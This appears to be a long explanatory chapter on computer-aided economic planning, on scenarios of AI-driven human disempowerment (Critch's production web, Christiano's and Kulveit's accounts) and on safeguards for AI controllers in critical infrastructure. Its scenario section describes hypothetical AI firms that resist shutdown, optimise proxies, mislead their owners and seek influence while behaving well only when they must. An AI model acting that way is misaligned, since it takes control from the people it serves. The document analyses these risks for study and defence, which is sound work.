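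The chandelier and cotton problems need different remedies. The chandeliers' weight was measured accurately but was the wrong thing to measure. This is the failure described by the theorem on incomplete objectives, and a better objective could have helped. No objective would have helped with the cotton, because the reports were false. The greenhouse thermometer could also give wrong readings if it drifted, but the people reporting the cotton had something to gain from wrong figures.

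### Telex machines in Chile

After Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, his government took control of well over a hundred firms and had few experienced people to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design Project Cybersyn, a system for coordinating the firms.

Telex machines, which sent typed messages over telephone lines, linked the firms to Santiago. Each plant was meant to send a few daily figures, such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. Staff in Santiago fed the figures into a mainframe computer. Beer turned production figures into three ratios:

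- productivity = actual output ÷ what the plant could make now
- latency = what the plant could make now ÷ what it could make without its bottlenecks
- performance = productivity × latency

If a cement mill makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80 with its present resources and could make 100 without its bottlenecks, the ratios are 0.75 (60/80), 0.80 (80/100) and 0.60 (60/100). A program called Cyberstride compared new readings with the plant's recent record to estimate whether a change was a chance variation, a lasting shift or the start of a trend. If the mill's productivity, the first ratio, fell from 0.75 to 0.60 and stayed there for several days, the program would flag a lasting drop. Under the design, the warning went first to the plant's own managers, and to a higher level only if they had not solved the problem within an agreed time.

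The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners who opposed the government went on strike and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the machines to find out where food, fuel and working trucks were, and to direct about 200 trucks that were still running. This fast communication between people helped keep supplies moving, while Cyberstride and Cybersyn's unfinished operations room contributed little. The strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

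Cybersyn was a monitoring system whose software had no authority to run a machine, set a price or order an investment. It also had no power over private firms, foreign lenders or the money supply, and Chilean prices more than doubled in 1972. The historian Eden Medina reports that by May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms, accounting for half of that sector's revenue, had joined to some degree. The military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and then abandoned the project, before anyone had measured whether it raised output.

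Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, considers Cybersyn important because it combined local data collection, selective warnings and human decisions. The project never tried to find the best plan for a nation by computer, so it did not show that this was possible.

### Mises, Hayek and Lange

Economists had argued about whether such a plan was possible since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises published an essay on economic calculation under socialism. One of his examples is a proposed railway, whose builders have to compare the steel, labour and land it would use with the transport costs it would save. In a market, they can make this comparison in money. If the state owns all the steelworks and land, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices and the builders cannot tell whether the railway is worth building.

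Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied to Mises in the 1930s that a planning board could find usable prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each good, raise it if demand exceeded supply, and lower it if supply exceeded demand. Kantorovich's shadow prices were later another answer, since a planner can calculate them without a market.

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued that the main problem was getting the data, not solving the equations. No planner can ever have all the data the equations need, Hayek held, because much of it is what particular people know about their own time and place. A shipper, for example, may know which vessel will otherwise sail half empty. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. Most users of tin do not need to know why, because the higher price is enough to make them use less.

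In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange dismissed the difficulty of solving the equations, asking "so what's the trouble?" when a computer would solve them in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old and slow computing device whose prices can swing without settling. But he accepted that some problems would be too big for any computer, and that sales to consumers would have to confirm its forecasts. He also pointed out that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, which can create new wants, as the television industry did. Lange answers the objection about computation but not the one about knowledge, because he assumes that somebody can supply the data for the equations.

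### Twelve million products

Lange's confidence about computing time was premature. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how long it would take to compute an optimal plan. The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and good commercial software in 2012 could solve a linear program with that many variables in minutes. But a plan also has to specify where each product goes, since a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, and with 1,000 locations the number of variables rises to 12 billion.

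For the standard algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. Multiplying n by 1,000 multiplies the limit by about 30 billion, which would turn one second of computing into about 1,000 years. As far as anyone knew, it would be no easier to calculate only the shadow prices and let firms trade at those prices.

This estimate is probably far too pessimistic. The same formula allows about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for 12 million variables, which would take a computer doing 100 billion steps a second nearly two million years. Yet Shalizi says software solved problems of that size in minutes. The software is so much faster than the formula suggests largely because most products need only a few inputs, so nearly all the entries in the table are zero and the software can skip them. A national plan would also consist mostly of zeros, although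 shared resources such as labour would still link its parts.

Shalizi's other objections have held up better. Linear programming assumes that doubling every input doubles the output, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full. Fixed costs like this can make a problem much harder, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Planners could split the economy into small problems and solve each separately, but each part would then behave much like a firm that ignores the others.

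### The algorithm of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, which Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is at most some fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the data contain. A month earlier, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) had called the existence of such an algorithm an outstanding open question.

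Older algorithms with a polynomial guarantee were only weakly polynomial, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of steps they took could also grow with the number of digits in the input. If a table took 2.0000001 sheets of plywood instead of 2, the guarantee would allow more steps.

The result settles a major theoretical question, but it does not by itself make planning fast. A factory's records rarely justify more than a few digits, so numbers with many digits were not the main obstacle. A polynomial guarantee can also permit an enormous number of steps. For example, n^10 is a polynomial, and for 1,000 variables it equals 10³⁰. Guarantees are a poor guide to speed. The simplex method, an older algorithm that many planners already use, runs much faster than theory can explain, according to Huiberts's talk *Analyzing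 the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026). Only tests on real planning problems could show whether the new algorithm beats existing software. Planners also have to give the new algorithm the points for tables and benches, as they do with the old ones.

### What AI changes in the old argument

Modern AI weakens the objections about calculation and forecasting. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), AI may also weaken Hayek's argument, because it can turn a local manager's know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and can process far more of that data than people can. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies already decided when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples.

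In their model, a company has N local managers, and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

where λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters coordinates everyone, and α is the share of the uncoordinated yield that the manager could get alone. Take ten shops and α = 0.5. If headquarters can follow only two shops, coordination has to make effort about 8.1 times as productive. If AI lets it follow all ten, 1.6 times is enough.

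In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. For example, it could give a café owner the marketing and supply chain know-how that a franchise provides, so the owner no longer needs the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. That doubt seems right, because the model leaves out two of the hardest problems that Soviet planners faced. It starts from an agreed measure of what the company produces, and its managers never send false reports.

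An AI planner will also lack some local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI performs worse in rare situations with little data, though they expect this gap to shrink. Past sales data are not enough to fully predict what people will think of a product that does not exist yet.

Simulations have not settled the matter either. Fernández Salguero compared a computer planner with a market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. On a combined score for shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. But he warns that the design favours the planner. In a typical run of the market version, 41 per cent of sectors had no firm. The planner also used the full table of inputs, while the market's firms did not, so the two were not really running the same economy.

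Honest reporting remains a problem however good the model is. Satellites and sensors could have exposed much of the missing cotton, because fields are visible from above. They would have been less useful against a director who claimed his machines could make 100 units a day when they could make 130, since spare capacity leaves no trace until someone uses it. Fernández Salguero tested penalties that made one kind of exaggeration unprofitable, but he points out that this does not prove they would stop other lies or collusion between managers. Smaller rewards for meeting targets give managers less reason to lie, but also less reason to work hard.

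Agreeing on the objective is even harder. If the workshop's planners value a table at 70 points instead of 50, the best plan changes from 20 tables and 60 benches to 50 tables and no benches. The computer solves either problem equally well. Kantorovich sometimes avoided choosing values by fixing the proportions of goods and maximising the number of complete sets, but someone still had to choose the proportions. With three benches to every table, the workshop again makes 20 tables and 60 benches.

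Shalizi argues that no person could form real preferences about millions of goods, and that voters could at best compare summaries of rival plans. Officials would then fill in the details according to their own values. AI could ask every citizen what they want and predict how each plan would affect them, but it would still need a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. A market's rule is to give more weight to people with more money. Shalizi points out that this is also a choice of values, and that it can leave poor people hungry while food goes to those who can pay.

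## Critch's scenario of a fully automated production economy

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021), an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells several versions of a story about an economy that nobody plans. Automated companies supply one another so efficiently that they no longer need human workers or customers, and humanity dies out. Critch calls this network of companies the production web. The stories are thought experiments without data or a formal model, but they are detailed enough to show what would have to be true for them to happen.

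### From management software to failing water supplies

The first version unfolds slowly, and most of its steps look like improvements:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build assistants that study a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that don't fall behind.
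3. The most automated firms close deals faster. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another and with robotic factories that can make almost anything.
4. One firm develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
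5. Goods become very cheap. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits.
6. People finally realise that the firms' objectives leave out human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen gradually run out, but the machines keep working.

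Each firm roughly maximises production in its own industry. This goal emerged when developers trained the early software to run businesses productively, though nobody chose it as a final goal. The firms keep pursuing production even though it no longer serves the purpose it was a proxy for.

In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate too, so there are still payment records, and governments demand reports on how the firms benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. The fastest version starts with programs that trade in a new digital currency. Within a year they are giving away houses, and in the second year they build factories that each produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would grow to about 60 million in ten days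 if none ran out of materials, which is far beyond anything in real industry.

### A process that does not depend on who takes part

The versions end the same way, although different people and machines carry out the steps. Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead.

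In the production web, competition keeps the industry automating even if one firm slows down to keep people in charge, because that firm's customers move to faster competitors. It makes little difference whether firms automate management or engineering first.

This affects which remedies could work. Persuading one walker to skip the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, Critch argues that correcting or closing one company may achieve little unless competition among all the companies also eases. He does not think all such processes are bad, since companies could, for example, compete to supply better ways of regulating AI.

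### Five premises

The stories depend on at least five premises, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

1. **AI can do all the work of a firm, including management.** In the plants described so far, software mostly recommends settings or controls a narrow range of equipment. But AI is improving quickly, and Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence before the end of 2029.

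2. **Firms that keep people in charge soon lose out.** The savings in the Trane buildings were too small to ruin an owner who did without the software. A reader who reviewed Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. The pressure could grow, however. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a firm can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, while human workers take years to train and come with payroll taxes and safety rules.

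3. **Automated firms can sustain one another without human customers.** Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures. A closed web would have to replace their demand with its own, as when a mine buys robots to dig metal for more robots. This is possible in principle, but no existing industry comes close.

4. **Nobody corrects the firms in time.** Owners, customers and governments would all have to fail, including those who saw the danger early.

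5. **The firms use up what people need.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how an optimiser can run down whatever its objective omits, but their model has no prices. In a market, scarce water becomes expensive, and firms can profit by supplying more of it as long as people can pay. The premise is therefore much more plausible if people have already lost their incomes. Oxygen is the weakest example, since burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use up less than 1 per cent of what the atmosphere holds.

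If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time. Changing the order of events does not change this figure, because every version of the scenario needs all five premises. In 2021 Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of race at 10 per cent or more this century. By 2024 he put it at 50 per cent, on top of a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. These are personal judgements, and he does not derive them from the stories.

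### How people would lose control

The fourth premise needs the most explanation, because shareholders would still legally own the companies. In Critch's account, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, perhaps after the AI has warned the board of the risk. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants to stop alone.

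Customers can boycott a company only if they have money to spend elsewhere, and most people earn that money by working. In the stories, low prices also keep customers content. American competition law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, so a firm that sells good products very cheaply is hard to sue under it.

Governments have more power than either, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they too would come to need people less. They compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to taxpayers. A government could tax the automated firms and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so this outcome isn't inevitable. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay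 taxes.

### Would an AI that serves its owners do this?

Commenters on Critch's post debated at length whether the stories describe a new problem. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI do what people want), thought they mostly describe the familiar alignment problem, with management assistants failing their own users in many firms at once. If each AI did serve its user, Kosoy added, people could ask the AIs to work out how to cooperate.

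Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how the shareholders' interests could disappear if every machine in the firm served them. He argued that an AI chief executive working for its owners would tell the board where events were heading. If water ran short, it would try as hard to get water for the owners as other machines tried to get electricity for the factories.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is 99.99 per cent aligned may seem good enough, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. He described boards that knowingly accept slightly less control each year to keep up. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a clear case of misalignment.

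Even if every AI obeyed its owner perfectly, the owners could still end up worse off. In an invented example, a thousand firms share an underground water supply. Each firm can earn €1 million by pumping more, but its extra pumping causes €5 million of damage, spread equally over the thousand owners. An obedient AI reports that pumping will earn its owner €1 million and cost that owner only €5,000, so the owner approves. When every firm pumps, each owner gains €1 million and suffers €5 million of damage. The harm is an externality, and the owners need an enforceable agreement to prevent it.

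Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that governments could enforce one. The United States, its allies and China accounted for more than two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry. They have regulated companies over much smaller dangers, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they would die along with everyone else. Critch feared that no single step would be alarming enough to make them act. A faction that favours faster automation might gain a small advantage in one country, and a rival country would then copy it.

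Christiano also doubted that caring about people costs enough to matter. Suppose every owner earns the same return, and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested. Then

final share of wealth ÷ initial share = G^(s/s̄ − 1)

where G is how many times larger the economy becomes, s is the fraction of income that one owner reinvests, and s̄ is the average fraction. In Christiano's example, the average owner reinvests 99 per cent and one owner reinvests 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs. By the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, this owner still has 69 per cent of the original share. (Christiano's own rough estimate was about half.) An owner who reinvests only 50 per cent keeps about 1 per cent.

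Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he expected careless firms to gain a large advantage early on. Under the formula, if human approval halves a firm's return, its share shrinks about as much as that of the owner who reinvests only half. How much human oversight slows a firm down is therefore crucial, and nobody in the debate had measured it.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how the automated firms would cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, in which they cooperate in ways that harm others. The boards' failure to slow down together is conflict. Critch also suggested that the production-minded parts of rival firms or countries would work together unusually well, which is closer to collusion. Christiano found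 this harder to believe, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money. The conflict is better supported than the collusion because it requires only ordinary self-interest.

By the end of their discussion, Critch and Christiano both accepted that an AI can serve its owner well and still be bad at bargaining with others. Critch also agreed with a reader who said that the story requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about priorities. Critch wanted more researchers to work on bargaining and shared governance, because technology companies already have commercial reasons to make their AI obedient. Christiano thought that work on alignment would usually do more good.

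### Easily measured goals and institutions that no longer need people

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a gradual catastrophe. It starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a powerful optimiser will find more ways to discourage reports. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures, as the Trane team revised its constraints. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to follow. Investors then own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

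In the second part of Christiano's account, failure comes more suddenly. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only because that is the best way to get it. During a war or a natural disaster, some automated systems fail, and their failures push others outside the conditions they were trained for (distribution shift), so the failures cascade. After that, the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

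Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot run without them. A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and they can pay because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, this link weakens, even if no AI seeks power and each system does exactly what its user asked. They extend the argument to culture, where ideas that ruined their followers used to die out with them but might survive if AI spread them.

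| Account | What drives the change | What the AI does wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Competition between firms | Drifts slightly further from its owners' wishes at each step | Resources that people need run out |
| Christiano, first part | Optimising what is easy to measure | Raises the proxy at the expense of the real goal | People slowly lose influence |
| Christiano, second part | Training that rewards influence-seeking | Behaves well only while it has to | A sudden chain of failures |
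| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Possibly nothing | People permanently lose influence, and perhaps their livelihoods |

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. This could be hard to recognise while it was happening. In their simplified picture of automation, wages rise at first, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before the last task is automated, so rising wages would be little reassurance.

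### Criticism and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people also resist by striking, protesting and electing new governments, and the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect it to weaken as governments automate their police and armies, and countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Neither side offers a way to estimate which force would be stronger.

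A second criticism is that AI would be more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone. Critch's 2024 post partly combines the two outcomes. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that abandons human needs, and to gain power by doing so until they die too. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because it would be obeying these people. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he estimates that 1 to 10 per cent of AI developers would accept human extinction. The sample is informal, and what people say in conversation is weak evidence of what they would do.

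This change answers Christiano's question about owners, but it makes competition less central to the story. A commenter on the 2024 post objected that technology advanced enough to replace all of industry could probably also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, so the slow process might never finish.

Critch's proposed remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming and education, so that they have the money and political influence to defend human interests. He has co-founded a health-care company, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. The same comment questions how such a policy would work in practice. A farm can also sell crops for fuel as easily as for food, so the line between the two kinds of industry is not clear.

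*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the assumption by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people fairly well today. If institutions already serve people badly, societies may be less able to notice and correct disempowerment than Kulveit and colleagues' proposals require. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the main argument and treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if each AI serves its user. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that thoughtful critics often avoid the core argument, which may be true but is not evidence for the scenario.

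### Early steps that are visible in 2026

Some of the first steps in Critch's scenario are already happening. AI places bids in electricity markets, and Foxconn uses AI agents in its factories. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI companies already lobby against some regulation and that countries compete to develop AI.

These examples support the first premise and part of the second. They do not show that firms with more human control are going out of business. The closest evidence on interaction comes from simulations, such as RAND's model of a grid. No known group of automated companies trades mainly with other automated companies and could survive without human buyers.

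Regulation has not weakened in every case either. PJM asked for new rules after data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid, but that fault was sudden, easy to measure and expensive for a powerful organisation. A slow loss of human influence would have none of these features.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. They also suggest watching the share of national income that goes to workers, which they say has been about 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century. A fall in that share would not by itself confirm Critch's scenario, because the money could go to human shareholders who still decide how to spend it. A clearer sign would be automated firms that traded mostly with one another and kept growing while sales to households fell.

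## Limits, overrides and rules for AI in critical systems

Industry's main protection against a faulty AI controller is ordinary safety engineering, most of which is older than AI. Engineers assume that any controller will sometimes be wrong, so they surround it with simpler devices that limit the damage. Laws written specifically for AI are newer, and many of them do not apply yet.

### Limits, interlocks and backup controllers

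Suppose a learned controller fills a water tank that overflows at 10 metres, and the level rises by 0.2 metres a minute when the inlet valve is fully open. The simplest safeguard is a few lines of ordinary code that reject any target level above 8 metres and any valve movement faster than 20 percentage points a minute. Google's local checks, the spending limits in the Beer Game and the small moves in RAND's grid simulation work in a similar way. Limiting the action prevents a single huge mistake, and limiting its rate gives people and other safeguards time to react. Neither limit prevents a series of small moves in the wrong direction, since the valve can still go from shut to fully open in five minutes.

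An interlock adds protection that does not depend on the software. In the tank, it could be a separately wired float switch near the top that cuts power to the pump. If the controller lets the water get too high once in ten years and the switch fails one time in 100, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. This holds only if the two fail independently. If both relied on the same gauge, a stuck gauge would disable both and the tank would overflow.

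Interlocks also need maintenance. In December 2005 the gauge stuck on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it could not work because the padlock that held it in position was missing. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

An interlock usually stops the equipment, which can do harm in itself if the tank supplies a hospital. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one while the plant can still recover. Trane's old rules had this role in the cooling trials. The hard part is deciding when to switch. If the backup closes the tank's valve steadily over T minutes, the software checks the level every Δt minutes, and the water rises at r metres a minute with the valve open, then

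switching level = overflow level − r × (T ÷ 2 + Δt)

With T = 5 and Δt = 1, the backup has to take over at 9.3 metres. If someone later installs a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the backup has to take over at 8.6 metres. A backup still set to 9.3 would let the tank overflow, even though it worked as designed.

### From advice to control

Staged release limits the damage from unforeseen faults. CISA advises owners to test an AI system first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. Owners should also decide in advance how poor the system's results may get before the plant returns to conventional control. In a live plant, the software can start by giving advice, then act with approval, then control a few machines, as it did in the Chinese data centre.

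Good results at one stage are only partial evidence about the next. While software only advises, staff filter out its worst suggestions, so the plant's record doesn't show what would have happened if the software had acted alone. Even after n days without a serious failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the daily chance of one is below about 3/n, so a system with 300 such days could still fail one day in 100. This bound also assumes that future days resemble the trial, which may not hold if there is distribution shift.

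### A language model in charge of a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026) combined several of these safeguards in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and the lighter substance leaves mostly at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. In the study's standard simulated column, the top product had to contain 99 per cent of the lighter substance and the bottom product 1 per cent. Adjusting one end disturbs the other.

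The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, never operated a valve. Every five minutes the system went through these steps:

1. A program gave the model the current purities, flows and accumulated error.
2. The model proposed a purity target for each end, with a reason.
3. Fixed rules rejected impossible targets, and the model could revise its proposal up to twice.
4. A safety gate copied the current state of the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead. It checked nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and equipment.
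5. If the copy stayed within the limits, the targets passed through a rate limiter to a conventional controller, which moved the valves. If not, the gate substituted the last targets it had accepted and recorded which limit the proposal would have broken.

Rosenthal scored each run by adding up how far the purities were from their specification over an hour. Without the gate, the model scored better than model predictive control at bringing the column to specification from unusual starting conditions, with a 95th-percentile error of 59 against 162. But about half of the model's runs in this test failed to finish, so the comparison may overstate its performance. When the column was already on specification and the feed changed, the model's error was about ten times that of predictive control, at 3.9 against 0.38.

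Much of that error arose because the model misinterpreted its instructions, which were to minimise the error but did not define it. After a surge in the feed at one operating point, the model treated the drifting purity as its new target in 6 of 10 runs. In one of those runs, the lighter substance rose to 69 per cent of the bottom product instead of 1 per cent.

The gate kept such failures small, and at that operating point it cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49. But it did not bring the column back to specification, because it tested each proposal separately. If the purity has slipped from 1 to 1.3 per cent, a target of 1.3 per cent is safe for the next half hour, and so is a target of 1.6 per cent five minutes later. When a proposal did break a limit, the gate held the column at the last accepted target, which had already drifted. Adding one sentence to the instructions prevented the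 drift in all 20 runs at the two operating points where it had occurred.

### When the gate blocks a good target

The gate blocked 590 proposals in the 200 runs that used it, out of 250 in the main trial. Of these blocks, 534 involved the upper limit on the top product's purity, which was set at 99 per cent, the same as the target. The conventional controller often settled less than a tenth of a percentage point above this limit, so the gate treated normal operation as a violation.

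At one operating point where the model had behaved well on its own, this happened at the first decision. The gate had no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs stopped. Across the trial, 318 blocks replaced a poor proposal with the specification, 221 replaced the specification with the same value, and 51 ended the run. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly inside the limit.

Under normal operating conditions, the gate sometimes improved results by blocking the model's proposals. After a 20 per cent drop in the feed, it blocked 11 of every 12 and held the specification instead, which cut the median error from 0.198 to 0.061.

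The gate stopped every proposal that its simulation predicted would be unsafe, but it was designed to do so. The column was also a simulation, so the gate's copy matched it perfectly. A digital twin of a real column would contain errors, and the gate would let through any danger that the twin failed to predict.

### Why safe sites can add up to an unsafe sector

Each of these devices protects one site against known hazards. They can cause trouble when many sites use them, as the data centres' protection did in Virginia. Fallback controllers could have the same effect. If a faulty update sent 5,000 cold stores back to their old rules at once, and each started a 100-kilowatt compressor, demand would jump by 500 megawatts.

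Limits on each action also protect poorly against slow harm. A pump limited to lowering the water table by a centimetre a day can still lower it by 3.65 metres in a year. A minimum water level would prevent this, but only if someone measures the level and all the farms that share the water observe the same minimum. The weeds in Arkansas similarly multiplied even though every spraying decision was within the machine's normal settings.

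### Proving safety in advance

Tests cover only the situations that someone tries. A proof can cover every situation in a model. For a controller π, engineers look for a safe region S such that

f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S for every state x in S and every allowed disturbance w

where f gives the next state. If the plant starts in S, it can never leave. The calculation for the tank is a small proof of this kind.

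Large learned models are much harder to analyse. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has precisely described everything it should do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking what the AI produces. People would supply a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. An AI would then design a controller along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. People would not need to trust the AI, because a false proof would fail the check. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this idea, and named balancing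 electricity grids as a possible use.

This remains research, and no working grid seems to depend on such a proof. AI has become much better at writing proofs, so the harder part is now the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about a model gives no comparable guarantee about the physical world, because nobody can measure the world completely enough. The larger pump in the tank example is a simple case of this problem.

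A specification, like an objective, can leave out something people value. To prove that a whole sector is safe, engineers would need a model of every operator's software, but competitors keep their software secret and update it often.

### People as the last safeguard

Human supervisors can notice problems that no limit covers, but automation can make their job harder. In 1994, before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause further errors, and advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with that of real faults. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks a day, catches 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal readings. With one real fault a day, operators will see about 100 false alarms for every real alarm.

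Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the rare emergencies that need the most skill. Few studies have measured lost skill in plants that use AI, but there is some evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When the doctors later worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study only compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed.

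CISA recommends that staff keep practising manual operation and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. This will be difficult on electricity grids, where Stewart and colleagues warn that decisions are becoming too numerous and complex for people to follow, and that people may stop understanding the system the AI depends on. They suggest matching safeguards to the consequences. Automatic protection of the grid may need a fallback and manual control, while a customer's energy report can be more automated.

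Investigators also need good records when something goes wrong. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why", though this is one person's judgement rather than a survey finding.

Saving a language model's prompt is not enough to reproduce its answer. Rosenthal could not exactly reproduce the column's behaviour even with the same random seeds. Rosenthal also asked the hosting company to turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning, but the company's software ignored the setting, so a record of only the requested settings would have been wrong. CISA advises owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

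### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers will have to assess risks, document the system, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Companies that use these systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months.

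These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this date is fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on another delay.

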